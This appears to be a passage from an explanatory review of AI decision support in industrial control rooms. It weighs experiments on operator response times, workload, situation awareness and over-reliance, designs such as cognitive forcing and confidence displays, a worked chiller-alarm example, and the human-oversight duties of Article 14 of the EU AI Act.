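After 30 to 45 minutes of training, all participants worked through three scenarios in the same order. In the first, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed, and they had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed, and they had to switch to a slow-starting backup and reduce the pump's power while it started. The third was the reactor scenario, which included a flood of alarms.

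*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, *Processes*, 2024) compares 23 people without AI support to 25 with it. These are almost certainly groups 3 and 4 of the same experiment, because one of the article's tables still has the labels G3 and G4, and the article's statistical results nearly match those in the later analysis of the simulator logs by Amazu and colleagues. For example, the p-values for the time to the first action in the third scenario are 0.14 and 0.153.

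Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) examine the same two groups again in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*. The reported numbers of participants don't quite agree, since four equal groups would have 23 people each, but counting these papers as separate confirmations would count the same people several times.

### How the software found a fault

The decision support used a Bayesian network, a model that links readings, faults and outcomes by probabilities. It looked for readings that did not belong together:

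conflict = log [ P(e₁) × … × P(eₙ) / P(e₁, …, eₙ) ]

Here e₁ to eₙ are the current readings and settings. The top of the fraction is how often they would occur together if they were unrelated, and the bottom is how often they should occur together according to the model. A positive result means the readings and settings conflict.

For example, suppose automatic control is on 95% of the time and the nitrogen flow is low 5% of the time. If these were unrelated, they would coincide 4.75% of the time. But automatic control normally keeps the flow up, so in the model they coincide only 0.1% of the time. The conflict is log(0.0475 / 0.001), or about 3.9. The software then checks whether adding a possible fault removes the conflict. If the valve is faulty 0.2% of the time, and all three conditions coincide 0.09% of the time, the value falls to about −2.2, so a faulty valve would explain the readings.

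The software chose a remedy by predicting up to ten minutes ahead and weighting the cost of each possible outcome by its probability. In the first scenario, it recommended switching to manual control and setting the nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. A second program, trained by trial and error, narrowed this to 5.6. The participant saw the fault, its possible consequences and a short list of actions in one box.

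### Faster responses, except in the hardest scenario

The table gives the average times in seconds from Mietkiewicz and colleagues, who used data from 21 people in each group.

| Scenario and measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Pressure control fails** | | |
| First action | 276 | 107 |
| Main correction | 339 | 259 |
| **Nitrogen supply fails** | | |
| First action | 267 | 63 |
| Main correction | 361 | 155 |
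| **Reactor cooling fails** | | |
| First action | 190 | 117 |
| Time before losing control of the temperature | 788 | 680 |

The AI group took its first action much sooner in the first two scenarios and made the main correction much sooner in the second scenario. The other differences could be due to chance.

The last row shows how long participants in this scenario lasted before losing control, up to a maximum of 1,080 seconds, as Amazu and colleagues explain in the log analysis. Mietkiewicz and colleagues label it "response time", which makes 680 look better than 788. The AI group lost control nearly two minutes earlier on average, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

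The AI group probably reacted faster in some cases because the software could report a fault before the first alarm sounded, while the other group had to wait for the alarm. The AI group had less serious consequences in the second scenario, but the share of participants who failed did not differ significantly between the groups in any scenario.

The simplest change, colouring the alarms by priority, seems to have helped most in the alarm flood. In the reactor scenario, group 2 failed less often than group 1 (p = 0.034) and lasted longer (p = 0.002). Amazu and colleagues ran 31 tests on these two groups, so one or two would probably have been significant by chance, but the second result is fairly strong. Moving the procedures from paper to screen made little difference beyond a faster correction in the first scenario.

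### Did workload fall?

Mietkiewicz and colleagues conclude that decision support reduced workload, but their evidence is weak. Participants completed the NASA Task Load Index after each scenario, which averages ratings of mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. The overall index did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.59 or 0.21, depending on the test).

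Only frustration was significantly lower with AI support (p = 0.04 or 0.02). Testing six unrelated ratings, each at the usual 5% level, gives about a one in four chance that at least one will look significant when nothing has changed. The AI group's heart rate was also lower, but the result was borderline and came from only 31 people.

It seems safer to say that the support made the work less frustrating. An operator could welcome that even if the work took just as much thought.

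### Did awareness fall?

Scores on the SPAM questions were lower with AI support, which Mietkiewicz and colleagues report as a significant fall in awareness. But in the list of questions published by Amazu and colleagues, the questions are worded differently for the AI group.

| Stage | Question without AI | Question with AI | AI group's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling the alarm | Which alarm should be checked first, and why? | What is the decision support about? | Lower |
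| Planning | Why is the alarm active, and what do you intend to do? | What was the suggestion about, and was it clear what to do and why? | No significant difference |
| After acting | What will now change in the system, and why? | The same | Lower |

At the first stage, one group had to choose between alarms while the other had to describe the software, so the difference in scores may be a poor measure of what they knew about the plant. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) also reports a difference in timing. Many participants answered the first question around the sixth minute, but people with AI support could face it as early as the second, so they may have had less time to take in the situation.

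Answers to the question asked after participants acted are better evidence because both groups had to predict what would happen next, and the AI group still scored lower (p < 0.01). However, the researchers scored the answers themselves and would have known which participants had AI support.

The self-ratings did not show the same fall, as none of the ten SART ratings differed significantly between the groups. Either awareness fell less than the SPAM scores suggest, or people didn't realise what they were missing. Abbas and colleagues report increased awareness in their abstract, but in their results the AI group scored lower on both SPAM and SART.

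### Did people depend on the software?

Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that awareness fell because people relied too much on the decision support. The experiment can't show whether people would also follow wrong advice, because the researchers treated the software's recommendations as correct.

It isn't clear that people relied heavily on the AI. Observers saw many members of the AI group use the on-screen procedures instead, and some turned to the AI only when short of time. Others tried to follow both, thought the two conflicted, and gave up on the AI. Some didn't notice its suggestions straight away.

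The eye-tracking data partly support the idea of dependence. During critical alarms, the AI group as a whole looked more at the suggestion than at the procedures, although some individuals looked only at the procedures. The number of plant displays that people opened did not differ significantly between the groups in any scenario, so there is no sign that the AI group stopped looking at the plant.

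Within the AI group, Abbas and colleagues found that people who followed the suggestions more closely tended to have higher SPAM scores, as did those who rated the suggestions as more explainable. This is only weak evidence against the idea that dependence reduces awareness. Two of the three SPAM questions for this group were about the software, so anyone who had read the suggestions carefully would score higher. Abbas and colleagues also checked many pairs of measures and highlighted correlations above 0.4. With about 25 people, roughly one in 20 unrelated pairs would pass that threshold by chance.

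### How good advice could leave an operator knowing less

Decision support could reduce operators' awareness even if they don't trust it blindly, by removing the steps through which they learn about the plant. The experiment's ordinary procedures required operators to investigate the problem, act, and then check the result. Mietkiewicz and colleagues say the AI's version was shorter because it kept only the necessary actions.

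When the pressure control fails, an operator without AI support opens the tank display and sees that the nitrogen flow is low even though automatic control is on. She switches to manual, raises the flow and watches the pressure recover, which shows her how flow affects pressure and roughly how quickly. With AI support, she can read "control valve failure", enter 5.6 and move on. She has fixed the fault just as well, but if the pressure starts to fall again, she has less idea of what to expect.

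This account fits the lower scores on the question about what would happen next. However, the experiment did not test the account directly, because it did not compare people who checked the result with people who didn't.

The opposite argument is that operators with decision support don't have to search through procedures, so they can give more attention to the rest of the plant. Some earlier evidence supports this. Abbas and colleagues describe an experiment in which 32 graduate students used software to identify the right procedure for abnormal events in a nuclear plant. The software cut errors and decision time by 25% each and reduced mental workload. But Mietkiewicz and colleagues point out that the researchers didn't measure situation awareness, so we don't know what the students did with the attention they saved.

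If the formaldehyde group had used spare attention to learn about the plant, we would expect higher awareness and perhaps more visits to the plant displays, but neither appeared. The data therefore lean towards some loss of awareness, mainly because of the one question both groups answered. The evidence is too weak to say how large the loss was or whether it would have affected later decisions.

Operators whose attention is freed by decision support can also get bored during the long quiet stretches of a shift. The American Nuclear Society's *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* warns of sudden spikes in mental demand after these stretches. An average workload score could hide both the boredom and the spikes.

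### Explaining the alarm or recommending the action

The experiment can't show whether explanations reduce awareness, because the AI group was told the fault, its consequences and the remedy together. These pieces of information could have opposite effects. Learning that automatic control is on but the nitrogen flow is low would direct the operator's attention to the plant, while an instruction to enter 5.6 would let her act without checking the plant's state.

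To separate the effect of explanations from that of recommended actions, researchers would need four groups of operators who all received the alarm at the same moment. One group would get only the alarm, another would also get an explanation, a third would also get a recommended action, and the last would get both. Everyone would then answer the same questions about the plant.

Research on agent transparency, or how much an automated system reveals about its reasoning, offers suitable tasks. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, includes six studies in which people responded to a system's proposals. In one, participants acting as air traffic controllers accepted or rejected its advice on keeping aircraft apart. In such a task, researchers can keep the advice the same and change only how much of the reasoning people see.

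In *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload*, Apak (2026) compared how three experienced operators of an automotive press line responded to warnings with and without explanations. Apak reports that explanations improved the operators' situation awareness, but the listed measures cover only response time, accuracy, workload and trust. The explained warnings also included recommended actions, so, as in the formaldehyde experiment, the effect of the explanations cannot be separated from that of the recommendations. With so few participants and no figures for situation awareness, the study adds very little evidence.

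### Professional operators and long-term use

Decision support may affect students more than operators, because a student with 45 minutes' training has little knowledge to rely on. An operator can often predict what the pressure will do without working through the procedure. But an operator who stops using that knowledge may also lose more than a student would.

*A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (2026) used eye tracking and simulator logs to test a model that estimates situation awareness. In the study, 33 licensed nuclear operators and eight other trained people worked in teams of two or three on a simulated steam generator leak. The study did not test whether AI support changes awareness, but researchers could use the same set-up to compare teams with and without support.

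Power-grid research has come closer to this question. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* describes a way to observe experienced operators using a recommender in a replica control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. Because of Covid-19 restrictions, each operator would work alone with the software instead of in a team. This setup leaves out a common source of awareness in real control rooms, where a colleague may mention something the operator has missed.

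The effects could also change over months of use. The formaldehyde session lasted about two hours, half of it training, and Amazu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study long-term effects. A low awareness score during a scenario shows that an operator lost track of that event, not that she has forgotten how the plant works. An operator who rarely diagnoses faults herself might gradually lose the skill, or she might learn from seeing hundreds of correct diagnoses. The earlier experiment on architectural styles suggests that people can learn this way, but only for beginners in a single short session.

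A plant could look for lasting changes in operators' understanding by testing them on a simulator before it installs the software and every few months afterwards, with the software switched off. It would need to compare them with a similar group that doesn't use the software, since those operators also forget how to handle rare faults.

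## Which designs keep operators checking without making them ignore true alarms?

Decision support can remove the steps through which an operator learns what her plant is doing. Designers can restore some of these steps, for example by asking for her own view before the software gives its diagnosis, but each one takes time and may also lead her to reject true alarms. In the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, attempts to improve reliance helped in seven, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. The evidence on the designs below comes mostly from controlled experiments with laypeople, so it shows how a design can work but not how well it would work in a control room.

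### Asking for the operator's judgement first

Cognitive forcing interrupts people so that they can't accept advice automatically. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" makes staff pause before deciding, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of delaying an AI's suggestion on American online workers and analysed results from 199 of them. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

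| Picking the ingredient | No AI | Suggestion at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was right (worked out from the rows above) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points, although people without any AI still did much better on the meals that the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because forcing also seems to have made people reject about five more correct suggestions in every 100. That estimate is uncertain because the averages used to calculate it have standard errors of two or three percentage points. The three versions of forcing did not differ significantly from one another, and people found them more complex than seeing the suggestion immediately.

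Suppose operators reacted the same way to the earlier detector for rare faults, which gave 9.5 true alarms and 19.8 false ones. With forcing, they would follow about three fewer false alarms but reject half a true one. They would avoid nearly seven false alarms for each true alarm they rejected, which is worthwhile only if a missed fault does less than seven times as much harm as a false alarm. That might be true of a leaking valve in a shopping mall, but not of an overheating reactor.

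Later tests are less encouraging. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), an experiment with 373 participants on assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), people who decided first and then saw an explanation comparing two options over-relied on the AI about as much as those who saw an ordinary explanation from the start. Whenever the AI's suggestion was wrong, the alternative beside it was even worse, which may have made the suggestion look good. A fault detector could create the same problem by showing a wrong diagnosis next to a much less plausible one.

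*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* found no overall gain from letting people ask for AI advice only when they wanted it. People who asked for advice were more likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong, probably because they were unsure. People who didn't ask did better when the AI was wrong and worse when it was right.

A first judgement can also be hard to give up. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 decisions in which 27 people had initially disagreed with an AI. Each extra point of confidence in their own answer, on a five-point scale, cut the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 42%, after controlling for whether the person or the AI was right. If half of people switched at a confidence of three, only a quarter would switch at five. An operator who has confidently judged a condenser clean may therefore reject a true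 alarm.

### Showing evidence for and against

Designers can also leave out the recommendation. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes that the user choose a possible explanation and the software then supply evidence for and against it. An engineer could ask for the evidence on whether the condenser has scale, then for the evidence on whether a sensor is faulty.

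Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version of this on a measure called weight of evidence:

weight = log [ P(reading | fault) / P(reading | no fault) ]

Suppose a chiller's condenser temperature is high 80% of the time when there is scale and 20% when there isn't. A high temperature then has a weight of log 4, or +1.4. If compressor power is normal 20% of the time with scale and 60% without, normal power has a weight of −1.1. If the two readings are otherwise unrelated, the weights add up to +0.3, slightly in favour of scale. But if only 1% of time windows contain scale, this evidence raises its probability to 1.3%. An engineer who sees only the weights could easily mistake a rare fault for a likely one, so the display needs to show the starting probability too.

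Le and colleagues found that people decided more accurately and relied less on the AI with this design than with a recommendation, though under-reliance rose slightly. A later experiment, *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), found no significant improvement, and its participants made little use of the evidence. An operator who only glances at which column is longer is in effect using the display as a recommendation.

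### Making the explanation quick to check

Explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than doing the task unaided, according to *AI Watchdog*'s summary of five experiments with 731 people. An operator can check "condenser temperature is 4 °C above normal for this load" in seconds if the trend is displayed beside it. If the explanation is a ranking of 51 sensors, diagnosing the chiller herself may be quicker.

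In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 online laypeople eight factual claims each, with an AI's verdict, its certainty and two evidence documents that opened with a click. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and certainty restated. Participants had up to five minutes per claim to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. The researchers recorded this choice and which documents participants opened, and asked them what they had based the decision on.

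| | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| People who opened every document | 55% | 57% | 83% |
| Decisions said to use the evidence | 65% | 71% | 68% |
| Decisions said to use the explanation | 59% | 61% | 34% |

The explanations made no significant difference to how often people followed the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They reduced checking, with far fewer people opening every document. Yet people with explanations reported using the evidence about as often as people without them. A plant that only asks operators whether they check the trends could miss a similar decline.

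Warren and colleagues suggest that easy access to evidence protected people from over-reliance. That is plausible, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without it. Participants could also choose "more research" without having to do any, whereas an engineer who made that choice would have to do the research.

The correlation of 0.425 mentioned earlier, between ratings and behaviour, comes from the same experiment, which also appears in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis submitted in July 2026. The thesis's summary calls the rating "self-reported reliance", but the questionnaire measured trust. The correlation is also doubtful. Warren and colleagues report negative correlations within all three groups, from −0.17 to −0.35, and the groups were too alike for these to combine into a clearly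 positive one. Some of these figures must be wrong, so the experiment can't show whether people who trusted the AI more also followed it more.

### Showing the situation before the advice

In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) asked whether people would recognise an AI's limits more easily if they first understood the situation. Online participants, who needed no relevant experience, decided whether a probe should attempt a landing on Mars. Some first saw the positions of navigation satellites, the weather and the angle of entry. Some of that group also had to answer questions about this information, such as which satellite was closest. Everyone then judged charts of the planned landing, saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision.

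In one phase, with 90 people, the AI was always right. In another, also with 90, it was right 60% of the time and failed in particular weather conditions, which participants had to discover for themselves. People with more information about the situation agreed with its wrong advice significantly less often, with agreement falling towards 40%. Their agreement with correct advice tended to rise, so they don't seem to have become generally suspicious. Their trust ratings did not differ significantly from those of people without the information.

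The extra information took more effort, and participants had no time limit. It also included the weather, which determined when the AI failed and which the comparison group never saw. The benefit may therefore come from having the relevant facts rather than from seeing them early. For a chiller, the equivalent would be to show the load, the outdoor temperature and any recent maintenance, if the detector's mistakes tend to depend on them.

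### Showing confidence that matches the record

Operators can use a confidence figure to decide which alarms need more checking, and facility managers have asked for one. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing the AI's confidence helped people follow its advice when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. In the meal experiment, however, a message giving the AI's confidence whenever that confidence was low worked no better than an explanation alone.

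People may respond to an AI's stated confidence even when it doesn't predict whether the AI is right. Warren and colleagues chose claims so that the AI was right equally often at high and low certainty, yet people used its verdict 63% of the time when certainty was high and 47% when it was low. The certainty figure came from a measure of the model's uncertainty other than the probability of its verdict. For one claim, the screen showed "False" with 31% certainty, although a 31% probability of "False" would have made "True" the more likely of the two possible verdicts.

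Detectors can also overstate the probability of a fault. Developers often train a classifier on equal numbers of faulty and normal examples because real faults are scarce. If such a classifier gives a 95% probability of scale, the odds of 19 to 1 are correct only if half of all chillers have scale. If only 1% do, the odds must be divided by 99, which gives about 0.19 to 1, or a probability of 16%. An operator who saw the unadjusted 95% would have no reason to check.

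A safer display would show how often similar alarms were right, such as "13 of the last 40 led to a confirmed fault". Operators would need only a few seconds to read it, but somebody must inspect enough equipment to know which alarms were true. An operator may also dismiss nearly every alarm with a low rate, including the true ones, so the plant still needs a rule for such alarms when the possible fault is dangerous.

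### Practising on wrong alarms and wrong explanations

Operators could learn a detector's weaknesses by encountering them in training. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes exercises that test whether people notice flawed AI advice, and notes that similar exercises could test for under-reliance. The proposal is not evidence that the training works.

Seeing cases that the AI gets wrong may not teach people much by itself. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. Its participants didn't know whether the system had been validated and probably assumed it made no errors. Trainers should therefore tell operators at the start that the detector makes mistakes, and roughly how often.

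A useful training session would include true and false alarms, with right and wrong explanations for each kind. A true alarm that points to the wrong sensor would let operators practise searching further, which the chocolate inspectors often failed to do. After each case, the trainer should give the correct reason as well as the correct diagnosis, or trainees may remember the wrong explanation.

Practicing with false alarms takes simulator time and may make operators trust true alarms less. If half the practice alarms are false but only a tenth of those in the plant are, operators may leave the session too suspicious. Trainers can check for this by counting rejected true alarms as errors too, and by retesting operators a few weeks later.

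### One chiller alarm, from alert to work order

A detector might flag a chiller in an office building with the alert "condenser: please check", without yet naming a fault. The alert appears beside trends for condenser temperature, compressor power and water flow, with the usual range for the current load. The engineer sees that the temperature is high and the flow reading is erratic.

She then chooses "faulty sensor" as her provisional answer, from options that also include "scale", "unusual load" and "unsure". This takes her less than a minute. The screen then shows that the detector's diagnosis is scale and that 13 of 40 similar past alarms were confirmed faults. It lists the high temperature as evidence for scale and the normal compressor power as evidence against it.

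The software suggests a check that could distinguish between the two diagnoses, scale in the condenser and a faulty flow meter. Scale slows heat transfer, which widens the temperature gap between the condensing refrigerant and the water leaving the condenser. A faulty flow meter alone would not do this. The engineer opens the trend and finds that the gap has grown from 2 °C to 4 °C over six weeks at similar loads. She also asks a technician to compare the flow meter with a portable one, and the technician finds that the installed meter is faulty too.

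In her work order, the engineer requests an inspection of the condenser tubes and a new flow meter, and she records the growing temperature gap. If the technician finds clean tubes, he can use the recorded gap to look for another cause, which he couldn't do if the order contained only "AI alarm: scale". He enters what he finds, and the result updates the record for future alarms. If the engineer had dismissed the alarm, the software would have scheduled another check of the temperature gap in two weeks, in case she was wrong.

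This check might take three minutes at the desk. Scale builds up slowly, so even a day's delay would probably make little difference. But the earlier detector raised about 14 alarms in an eight-hour shift, which would take 42 minutes to check, and checking the alarms from ten such detectors would take seven hours. There would be time for the full procedure if the software grouped repeated alarms and required the check only when the engineer disagreed with the detector or was about to order expensive work.

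### When the alarm can't wait

The nitrogen failure simulated in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) leaves much less room, because the tank's pressure keeps falling while the pump runs and the operator deliberates. Whether she has time for a forced check depends on a simple subtraction:

time to spare = time until harm − time the response needs

If the pressure will reach a dangerous level in five minutes and a backup supply takes four and a half minutes to start, the operator has 30 seconds to spare. A 30-second wait like the one in the meal experiment would use up all of that time. In an alarm flood, waiting 30 seconds on each alarm would take up at least half of the operator's time.

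People also rely on advice more when they are in a hurry. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), 28 people assessed pathology samples with an AI's help. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), their average reliance rose from 0.49 without time pressure to 0.55 with it, while their confidence barely changed. The increase is modest, but it happens when operators have the least chance of noticing a mistake.

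Engineers can do most of the checking for urgent alarms in advance by agreeing on a first response that is safe even if the alarm is false, such as slowing a pump. The operator can carry it out at once, then check the diagnosis before doing anything harder to reverse. Where no such response exists, the decision probably belongs with the automatic safety system.

### What the EU requires, and of whom

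*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act, which applies only to AI systems the law classes as high-risk, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system safely. The provider must also help them stay aware that people may follow the output without thinking or rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias.

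This duty covers operators' awareness of over-reliance but doesn't require proof that they avoid it. The article doesn't mention under-reliance. If a provider added a warning that made operators doubt every alarm, this clause would not require anyone to count the true alarms they then ignored.

The EU has postponed these duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an announcement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The change is already law (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026).

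One of the two ways an industrial detector can fall under the rule is as a safety component in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. *Recital 55*, part of the Act's introductory text, describes these components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people's health, safety and property. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives the example of AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. In *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald reads the Commission's draft guidelines as setting a narrow test, because a system has to meet several conditions at once.

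The other route covers AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate, such as certain machines. According to the European Commission's page *High-risk AI in regulated products*, the AI must be the product itself or a safety component of it. The product must also need an independent safety assessment. The July 2026 regulation also amended the EU's machinery law, so a manufacturer would have to check the current versions of both laws.

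A detector that looks for wasted energy in an office chiller is therefore unlikely to be high-risk, but one that protects a gas network from dangerous pressure could well be. Being in a power station wouldn't by itself make the anomaly dashboard at Boxberg a safety component. Chemical reactors aren't on the list of infrastructure, though a detector built into a reactor's safety equipment might qualify as high-risk through the product route.

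Even for a high-risk detector, Article 14 leaves the plant to decide who may overrule the detector, which alarms get a forced check, and how many true alarms it will accept losing for each false one avoided. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the plant to carry out, in proportion to the risk. The article doesn't prescribe cognitive forcing, a confidence display or a set time for checking. It requires two people to verify a result only for certain uses of remote biometric identification.
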